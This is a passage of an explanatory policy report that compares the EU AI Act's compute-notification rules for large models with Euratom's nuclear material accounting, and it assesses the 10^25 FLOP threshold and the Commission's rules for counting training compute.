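# EU AI Act compute notifications as a possible start of regional compute accounting

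## Background: the AI Act's rules for large models and the Euratom accounts they are compared with

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers the large models that underlie products such as chatbots. It requires a company that trains a model using more than a set amount of computation to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. Compute accounting means keeping and checking a record of computing capacity and its uses, so that large undeclared uses can be detected. A regulator would be doing this if it received such notifications for every big training run and could check them against the computing capacity that companies own or rent.

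Since the late 1950s, the Commission has run an accounting system for the civil stocks of uranium, plutonium and thorium in the member states, under the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Operators of nuclear plants measure what they hold, report each change, take inventory once a year and admit inspectors. The Commission also supervises the AI Act's rules for large models, and both regimes apply in the EU and fall under the Court of Justice of the European Union. These similarities make it easier to see what the AI Act's rules lack.

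### The AI Act and its rules for models

The Commission proposed the law in 2021 as a set of rules for AI systems, graded by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law, puts banned practices such as social scoring in the top grade. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, come next, and most systems fall into lower grades with few duties or none. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the starting dates for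 general-purpose models.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The Parliament's researchers give OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the company or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. Providers have the same duties wherever they are based, including outside the EU.

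A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, across all the stages that count. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of serious harm, on the scale of the whole EU market, that comes with the most capable models. Processor speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A processor that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^10 seconds, about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such processors working together would need between eleven and twelve days.

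Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from both duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

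These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, could talk to them but could not compel them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) lists the powers to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It also describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue fails. The Commission therefore expects to continue much as it did in the first year, mainly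 through talks.

### Why Euratom keeps accounts

Six countries signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it entered into force on 1 January 1958. Energy was short and the founders wanted a nuclear industry quickly. They wrote safeguards into the treaty, which let an authority check that operators use nuclear material only as they have declared. Their reason was largely commercial. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the United States, the world's largest supplier in the 1950s, would export nuclear material only for civilian use and only if it remained traceable. Preventing a German bomb was a further motive. The Commission runs the safeguards system, so Mildenstein's favourable verdict on it calls for some caution, but readers can easily check her account of the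 legal texts against the treaty.

Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that ores, source materials (such as natural uranium and thorium) and special fissile materials (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The Commission must also ensure that member states comply with the conditions of supply and with any safeguards obligations that Euratom has accepted towards a third country or an international organisation.

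Member states have handed nuclear material accounting over entirely to the Commission. Operators report directly to its Directorate-General for Energy, and their governments have no right to intervene in what they send. Unusually for a supervisor, the Community is also the nominal owner of the fissile material under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, though operators keep an unlimited right to use it.

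The treaty sets out the powers, and a Commission regulation, which the Council must approve, sets out the detail. Regulation 302/2005 served this purpose for twenty years. When the European Commission (2025) announced its replacement, it recalled that a 2022 evaluation had found that the industry and the Commission had applied the regulation successfully, but that advances in technology and in the nuclear sector had gradually made it less effective. The replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), took effect on 6 July 2025. New questionnaires for describing an installation have applied since 16 December 2025, but operators report stocks on the 2005 forms until new ones apply from 16 October 2028.

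### From the drawing board to the annual stocktaking

An operator's first duty, under Article 78 of the treaty, is to describe the installation. The 2025 regulation makes this duty begin much earlier. The operator of a planned reactor or fuel plant must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, and no later than its first application for a construction licence. The complete declaration is due at least 200 days before the first consignment of nuclear material arrives. Newcleo, a French company developing a lead-cooled fast reactor, began this process in 2025 for a plant that existed only as a design (World Nuclear News, *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review*, 2025).

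The questionnaire for reactors has 59 headings, including a map of the site, the routes that fuel takes through the building, the number and composition of fuel assemblies, each point where the operator measures material, the accuracy of those measurements, and where inspectors could fit seals and cameras. The operator must report any later change to the plant's purpose, type or layout at least 20 days before the work starts, and lesser changes no later than 30 days after the work ends.

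The Commission uses this description to draw up a decision addressed to the individual operator, which divides the plant into material balance areas. A material balance area is a zone where the operator can determine how much material crosses the boundary in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. The placement of the boundaries matters because each area has separate accounts. If a plant had a single large area, a surplus in one workshop could mask a loss in another. The decision also fixes the measurement points, the record-keeping procedures, the frequency of stocktaking, the seals and surveillance, and a list of the equipment the plant cannot run without.

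Article 79 of the Euratom Treaty requires operators to keep and produce records, which the regulation divides into operating records and accounting records. Operating records contain the raw evidence: shipping documents, a list of items and their locations, calibration results with estimates of random and systematic error, and a description of what staff did about any discrepancy. Accounting records show every change in stock, so the operator can state the book inventory, the amount that should be there, at any time. Operators record quantities in grams or smaller units. They must keep the records while the material is on site and for at least five years afterwards.

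The measurement systems behind Euratom accounts must meet the most recent international standards or match them in quality. No equivalent standard exists for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write one as of October 2026 and was referring providers to a code of practice in the meantime.

The operator must send the Commission an inventory change report for each material balance area every month, within 15 days of the month's end. If nothing moved, the operator still sends a report carrying forward the previous balance, so the Commission can tell a missing report from a month without changes. The operator must also send a special report without delay if it has lost material or thinks it may have, or if a container or barrier has changed so that somebody could remove material without permission.

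An operator that wanted to leave a shipment of nuclear material out of its books would have to rely on several other firms to stay silent. The shipper states a quantity and the receiver measures it again. The gap between the two figures is called the shipper/receiver difference. The regulation also covers people who never process the material. Carriers may accept it or hand it over only against a signed and dated receipt. Brokers who help to conclude a supply contract must keep the details of the deal, including the material's origin and destination, for at least five years after the contract expires. The Commission must be notified of larger exports at least eight working days before the material is packed, and of larger imports at least five working days before it is unpacked.

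Because accounts can be consistent and still wrong, the operator must count and measure the nuclear material physically present once every calendar year, and no more than 14 months after the previous stocktaking. It must send the Commission its programme for the stocktaking at least 40 days ahead, so that inspectors have time to attend. Within 30 days of the stocktaking, it must send a list of every batch found and a material balance report.

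### The material balance and the significant quantity

The material balance is the comparison of what the books say a site should hold with what the operator measures there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF. In its simplest form the equation is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, and the closing stock is the result of the new physical count. (In a real plant the inventory changes also include material produced in a reactor, lost through nuclear transformation or discarded as waste.) Take an invented plant that makes fuel containing plutonium:

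| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured last year | 120.0 |
| Receipts during the year | +45.0 |
| Shipments during the year | −50.0 |
| Book inventory | 115.0 |
| Closing stock, measured this year | 114.4 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.6 |

A plant's accounts can show 600 grams of plutonium missing even if nobody took any. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some powder sticks to pipes and glove boxes, so a plant that handles loose material will almost never find that its records and measured stock match exactly. A power reactor is easier to account for because its fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Whether a 600-gram discrepancy is worrying depends on how accurate the measurements are and how small a loss would be dangerous.

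The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, defines a "significant quantity" as approximately the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in the process. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the fissile isotope, uranium-235, and sets the quantity at 25 kg if the uranium is highly enriched (20% or more) and 75 kg if it is less enriched.

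The significant quantity determines how precise the measurements have to be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement error in the whole balance, and suppose that inspectors investigate whenever MUF exceeds 1.645σ. If no material has been removed, MUF will exceed this threshold by chance in 5% of balances. If someone has removed an amount M, the measured MUF will scatter around M, and it will exceed the threshold with 95% probability only if M is a further 1.645σ above it, so M must be at least 3.29σ. For M equal to 8 kg, σ can be at most about 2.4 kg.

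If σ in the example is 0.5 kg, the threshold is about 0.8 kg, so the 0.6 kg is unremarkable but a loss of 8 kg would be obvious. If the plant were fifty times larger with the same relative accuracy, the standard deviation would be 25 kg, about three times the significant quantity, and a thief could remove enough for a bomb without visibly affecting the annual balance. Even honest bookkeeping cannot fix this, which is one reason safeguards supplement the balance with seals, cameras and, where necessary, more frequent stocktaking.

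The AI Act does not define a significant quantity of compute. The nearest candidate is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the Act uses to classify models. If that threshold were used as the significant quantity, the total error in an account of computing capacity over a balance period would need to have a standard deviation of no more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Euratom's own regulation uses a different unit, the effective kilogram, to decide which sites and transfers face fuller requirements. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the operator multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is 625 kg of uranium at 4%, a typical grade for power reactors, but only about 1.2 kg at 90%. For natural uranium, it is ten tonnes. Operators of sites that customarily hold one effective kilogram or less have lighter duties,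 and transfers to or from a given state need advance notice only if they exceed one effective kilogram, singly or in total over twelve months. The weighting reflects how useful the material would be for making a weapon. The AI Act's threshold, by contrast, counts every FLOP equally, whatever the model learns from it.

### Inspectors

Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) allows the Commission to check these self-reported accounts by sending inspectors into the member states. It must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later visits. Once they have shown their credentials, inspectors may at any time enter any site, see any data and speak to anyone whose job involves the material or equipment, as far as the safeguards require. The state may send officials with them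 if this does not delay or hinder the work. If an inspection is opposed, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice for a compulsory order, and the President must decide within three days. Where delay would be dangerous, the Commission may issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

The treaty does not require inspectors to announce their visits. In practice, operators know the plan for most inspections in advance, because diverting material is technically difficult at many installations, especially power reactors, and surprise adds little there. The remaining inspections take place with no warning or at most 48 hours' notice. According to the Commission's report on 2020 and 2021, which Mildenstein cites in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, there were 82 of these in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them requested by the IAEA and carried out with its staff.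 Euratom has some 700 installations under safeguards, so even if each of the 62 inspections was at a different site, they reached fewer than one site in ten that year. Both were pandemic years and may be a poor guide to normal practice.

The Euratom inspectorate dates from 1960. The Commission recruits and employs the inspectors itself, so they do not depend on the government of the country they visit. On site, they verify the operator's records against the stock and check that the plant matches the operator's description. They report infringements to the Commission.

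Euratom inspectors' routine work is much weaker at finding things that no operator has declared. Mildenstein writes that measures aimed at undeclared activities, such as testing a site's surroundings for traces of radioactivity, are not a regular part of Euratom inspections, though her source is a 1997 study and may be out of date. That job falls mainly to the IAEA, which has had broader rights to information and access in the EU since 2004 under the Additional Protocol. This limitation matters for the comparison with AI because compute accounting is supposed to reveal large undeclared uses, and Euratom does that only where the undeclared use draws on material that is or once was recorded in someone's accounts.

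### The Commission's conclusion, and what happens when it is a bad one

The Commission uses the reports, the balances and the inspectors' findings to decide whether it is satisfied, as Article 77 requires, that no one has diverted material from its declared use. This is a judgement rather than a proof. A small MUF at a site with intact seals and consistent records supports the conclusion that nothing was diverted, while a large MUF leads to questions, remeasurement and perhaps another visit. The Commission may pass the data on to the IAEA, which must reach its own conclusion about the EU states that have no nuclear weapons. If the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its Board of Governors can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

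Against an operator that breaks the rules, Article 83 provides four sanctions, in rising order of severity:

1. a warning
2. the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
3. placing the undertaking under outside administration for up to four months
4. the withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material.

The list of sanctions does not include fines. The heaviest sanction stops the plant, which few operators could withstand for long. If a member state is at fault, Article 82 lets the Commission set a deadline and then go to the Court of Justice without the exchange of letters that EU law normally requires first.

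The Commission has rarely imposed sanctions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin lists eight sanction decisions from 1990 to 2006. The first placed the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration. The company went to court, and in 1993 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could act against past infringements as well as continuing ones. The other seven decisions were warnings, with recipients ranging from the reprocessing site at Sellafield in Britain to an engineering school in Spain. The short list could mean that operators comply or that the Commission prefers to settle things quietly. Either way, it shows that a system of this kind can operate for decades on reporting and inspection, with formal punishment available but rarely used.

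### A check on declarations and a law about products

Under Euratom's safeguards, the Commission checks whether nuclear material is used as declared, but the safeguards do not forbid any particular use. Article 84 prohibits discrimination based on the material's intended use, and France, a nuclear-weapon state, is subject to the same rules for its civil stocks as its neighbours. The system excludes material that is being processed for defence or is already in a military establishment. Mildenstein concludes that the treaty's provisions have economic rather than non-proliferation purposes, although the trust they create among trading partners also works against the spread of weapons.

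The AI Act is a law about the EU's internal market. Its rules for models address the harm a model might do once people across the EU can use it, and providers notify the AI Office so that it knows which of them have the extra duties on systemic risk. For that purpose, the AI Office needs information about the model, but not about how much computing capacity there is in Europe or what the rest of it was doing during training. The chapter on general-purpose models therefore places duties on the provider and none on the owner of the data centre where the model was trained, who would be the counterpart of Euratom's operator.

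Nuclear material is also easier to check than computation because it persists. An inspector can weigh plutonium in December that an operator reported in January. A FLOP is over once the processor has performed it, so there is no closing stock of FLOP to measure, although the chips remain, and perhaps the logs and electricity bills.

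## The 10^25 FLOP threshold: what it selects and whether it still fits

In practice, whether a provider has to notify the Commission usually depends on whether its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, however, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The evidence for this should come from appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The threshold serves as a shortcut because the Act presumes that a model above it has such capabilities.

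The "most advanced" test is relative, but the compute threshold that serves as a shortcut for it is fixed. A model that was at the frontier and above the threshold in 2023 has since fallen behind the frontier but is still above the threshold. Much of the dispute about the threshold comes from this mismatch.

The provider of a model above the threshold may try to show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the quality or size of the training data, the training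 compute or proxies such as cost and energy, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is much more useful for building a record of large training runs than the Commission's power to designate models, because providers must notify the Commission when they cross the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model only if it already knows about it.

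Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Delegated acts let the Commission change non-essential parts of a law, and the Parliament or the Council can block them but not rewrite them. The Commission therefore has a duty to keep the threshold current, but it also decides when the threshold is outdated.

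### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of such thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer uses more compute for training. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, either because somebody misuses them or because more people rely on them when they fail. These links are loose, but together they make compute a rough indicator of which models deserve a closer look.

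The stronger argument for using compute as the trigger is timing, because a regulator can learn of a model before it has been trained. Benchmarks require a finished model and user counts require a released one, but a company can estimate training compute before it starts, and has to because training is expensive. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, which state that training "takes considerable planning" and that companies allocate the computing resources in advance.

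The 10^25 FLOP threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups because reaching it takes a large, deliberate investment. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a thousand Nvidia A100s, a widely used type of AI processor, would need about a year at peak speed to reach it, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

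It is also hard for a developer to evade the threshold by using less compute, since the model would generally be worse. A company that rents out processors knows how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's model, so an outsider could in principle check the figure. For compute accounting, this is the most important advantage, because compute, unlike benchmark scores or user numbers, can be compared with a stock of machines.

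Heim and Koessler want the threshold used only to determine which companies must report and examine their models. They think the measures a company then takes against risk should depend on what the examination finds, and they believe the AI Act mostly takes this approach. The research behind their case is limited and comes from a small group of people. Lennart Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the main study of the threshold for the Commission. Another co-author, Jaime Sevilla, directs Epoch AI, which supplied much of the data.

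### Where compute and capability come apart

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose published figures for its V3 model imply roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Its reasoning model R1, built on V3, competed with the best American models in early 2025. A newer model can also be better than its predecessor with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

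Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are gradual and differ from evasion. Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use the compute saved for still larger training runs. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, faster than efficiency improved, as far as anyone could measure. This is a good answer if the aim is to find the few models at the frontier, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to catch every model above a given level of capability. Erben and colleagues advise against using a compute threshold for that purpose and would leave older capabilities to other rules once they become cheap to develop.

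A more awkward problem is that developers keep improving models after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, one of the main methods, usually uses about 1% of the pre-training compute. With a twenty-fold gain, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while its official compute total would hardly change.

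Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that later training was too small to matter for the count and that the scaling laws described pre-training anyway. The first claim is now harder to defend. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went into post-training, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier. They also explain that the threshold could fail altogether if companies stopped training larger base models and kept improving the ones they have, because capabilities would rise while the compute total stayed flat. They saw no sign of this when they wrote, shortly before GPT-5 came out. The estimate for GPT-5 fits the pattern, but one model is weak evidence for a trend.

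Some models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, also use a great deal of computation to reason at length before they answer. This computation doesn't count toward the training total, though it can make the same model much more capable for a customer who pays for longer reasoning. The defence of the threshold is that long reasoning works well only on a base model that already took a lot of pre-training. Erben and colleagues think so, though they cite research in which models with as few as 1.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, began to reason across a range of benchmarks. Computation at the time of use would in any case make a poor first filter, because it depends on customers and nobody knows the amount before release.

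Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a developer some of the benefit of compute that somebody else used. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists it among the threshold's weaknesses, along with efficiency and reinforcement learning. If the stronger model is above the threshold, its provider should at least have notified the Commission about it. But the second developer may be a different company in a different country, with fewer safeguards, and no notification would link the two models. How much of the first model's compute counts towards the second model's total depends on the counting rules.

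Heim and Koessler largely accept the objection that compute is a weak guide to risk, since some very large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. They argue that the better measures, such as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, are too slow and difficult to serve as a first filter, and that regulators should add them afterwards. Annex XIII provides for this in the EU. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre builds on one of the annex's criteria by proposing a model's number of users as an indicator of systemic risk, according to *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a summary from the civil-society project CADE. A user count would catch a popular small model, but only after release.

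On balance, the threshold is still a defensible way to choose which models to examine, and no other indicator is available as early. It is a poor measure of how dangerous those models are, and evidence since 2024 has further weakened the case for using it as one.

### How many models are above the line

The Commission has not published a list of notified models, so the best public count is Epoch AI's. In mid-2025 it had identified 33 models worldwide that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. Sorted by Epoch AI's estimates, they fall into these groups:

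| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Pangu Ultra |
| Over 2 × 10^25 and up to 10^26 FLOP | 14 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4.5 |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
| No figure, but probably over 10^25 FLOP | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

The 33 models came from 12 developers. Epoch AI found another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately or consider whether a developer offers the model in the EU. The list includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Aramco's Metabrain and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Because the count is worldwide, the number of models that developers must notify to the Commission could be smaller.

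Most of the figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33. Where a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. Providers know their own totals far more precisely, so honest notifications would be more accurate than any estimate outsiders can now make.

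Two lower-quality counts circulated in spring 2026, both attributed to Epoch AI. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, wrote that 12 models exceeded the threshold as of April, calling this a snapshot of Epoch AI's cumulative database. Twelve days later, its *Epoch AI May 2026* gave the number as over 30 and called the difference a surge. There can't have been such a surge, because Epoch AI had already counted 33 models in 2025. The higher number is close to that full count. The lower one must cover a narrower group, but the consultancy does not explain which. It may be a subset of the database, or it may be the number of developers, which was also 12 in the 2025 list. Neither number should be used as a count of notifications.

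Forecasts vary even more widely. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007 models.

### Which way the threshold should move

There are reasonable arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. There are also three reasons to raise it. Cheaper computing brings more and more companies over a fixed threshold, including some with modest resources. Society may adapt to capabilities that once seemed alarming. And the AI Office can properly examine only a limited number of models.

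Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures, the largest run is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the models with numerical estimates would exceed it, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023, so even a moving threshold would not select only the latest models. It would also leave a company unsure, when planning a run, whether the model will be above the threshold.

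If the Commission wants a short list, it will have to raise the threshold repeatedly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. Its central projection is around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is nearly as many as Epoch AI's other list had above 10^25 in mid-2025. The projection depends heavily on investment, with about 10 models by 2027 in the cautious scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one, but even the cautious scenario reaches 61 by 2030.

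### A review without a result

Governments began pressing for a change before the duties started to apply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Mistral, a French company, is the only developer from an EU country in Epoch AI's list. Its two listed models have estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so raising the threshold tenfold would release both from the presumption. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist prominent in AI safety, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

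The Commission planned to brief the member states at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider simplification of the EU's digital laws. In October the European Commission (2025) released six studies on how to classify general-purpose models, including the one by Erben and colleagues. The release made public the recommendation of 10^26 FLOP, which came from outside experts and did not bind the Commission.

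Early in 2026 the review seemed to be moving. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. This order is odd if compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, because the Commission would need the criteria to designate models that the threshold misses. By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In May the Commission's web page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, described the threshold as "currently under review".

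The Omnibus passed without settling the question. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an overview from November, describes new prohibitions, stronger enforcement tools and the postponement for high-risk systems. Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in September. No delegated act on the threshold had appeared publicly by December 2026, either in draft or in force, though the Commission might have been discussing one internally. Providers therefore entered the enforcement period under a threshold that the Commission had questioned.

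### What a higher threshold would do to the record

If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 would remain above it among the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure. The eight models without a figure all belong to OpenAI or Google. The higher threshold would therefore have cut the number of developers that could appear in the record from twelve to between two and four. New models have since crossed 10^26 FLOP, but the Commission would receive no notification from a company whose models had not yet reached it.

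The AI Office could still get some information about the smaller models. Their technical documentation must include the training compute, and providers must hand it over on request, but the AI Office would first have to know which model to ask about. Even less information would be available about open-source models below the new threshold, because they would regain their exemption from the documentation duty.

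The Act uses the same threshold to decide who reports to the Commission and who must evaluate models and reduce risks. The complaints about burden and about the AI Office's limited capacity mostly concern evaluation and risk reduction. Receiving a notification takes far less work than evaluating a model. Euratom separates reporting from heavier duties by giving small holders of nuclear material lighter duties while still requiring accounts from them. The Commission could not easily do the same by delegated act, because Article 51(3) allows it to change the threshold but not to separate the duties that depend on it.

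The loss would be greatest if the Commission wanted to compare notifications with existing computing capacity. If the smallest diversion worth detecting were 10^26 FLOP, the account could have a standard deviation of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, by the same calculation that gives 2.4 kg for plutonium. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the current notification threshold, would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

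## How a provider counts the compute of a training run

Article 51 sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but defines the quantity only as the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the total covers the work a provider does before deployment to make the model more capable, which includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pre-training. A provider could not calculate a total from this alone because it would not know, for example, whether to include a failed experiment or the training of a second model that graded the first one's answers.

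The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer most of these questions, mostly in an annex on training compute. They do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts differently needs a good reason.

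### What belongs in the total

The Commission did not attempt a complete list, because training methods change too fast. Its general rule is that a provider should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in particular everything that directly changes the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, in which everything that changes the parameters counts unless a specific exception applies. For the commonest activities, the Commission's rule and its exceptions work out like this:

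| Computation | In the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other work that changes the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
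| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find those ten. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. The exemption does not depend on who published the data, so as written it also covers a dataset the provider generated and released itself.

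Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a wider count that includes discarded branches of a project and recalculated results, since a developer could otherwise keep substantial parts of its work out of the total. They admit that research is hard to assign to a particular model, and this difficulty is the best argument for the Commission's exemption. An experiment that leads to a better training technique, for example, may benefit every later model the company builds.

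The Commission counts the compute used to train a model to refuse criminal requests, because this training changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if the developer could justify, in a form an auditor can check, the claim that it only reduces risk. The difference will rarely decide whether a model crosses the threshold, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training.

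The guidelines also define training compute more narrowly for models outside the systemic-risk class, including only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. This narrower count helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative test is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A provider can therefore have two correct totals for the same model, and only the wider one matters for the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

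It is less clear when the count ends. Recital 111 refers to work before deployment. But under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it, before or after release, and a provider below the threshold must monitor its total throughout. On this reading, a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold through later updates. A provider might argue that the recital excludes training after release, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

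### Two formulas and one training run

Providers may choose their own method of estimation. The Commission describes two, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

Nearly all general-purpose models learn through repeated passes over their data. In a forward pass, the model processes some data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of these double passes by the number of operations in each. For a large language model of the common transformer type, if it is dense (meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text), there is a shortcut:

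C ≈ 6 × P × D

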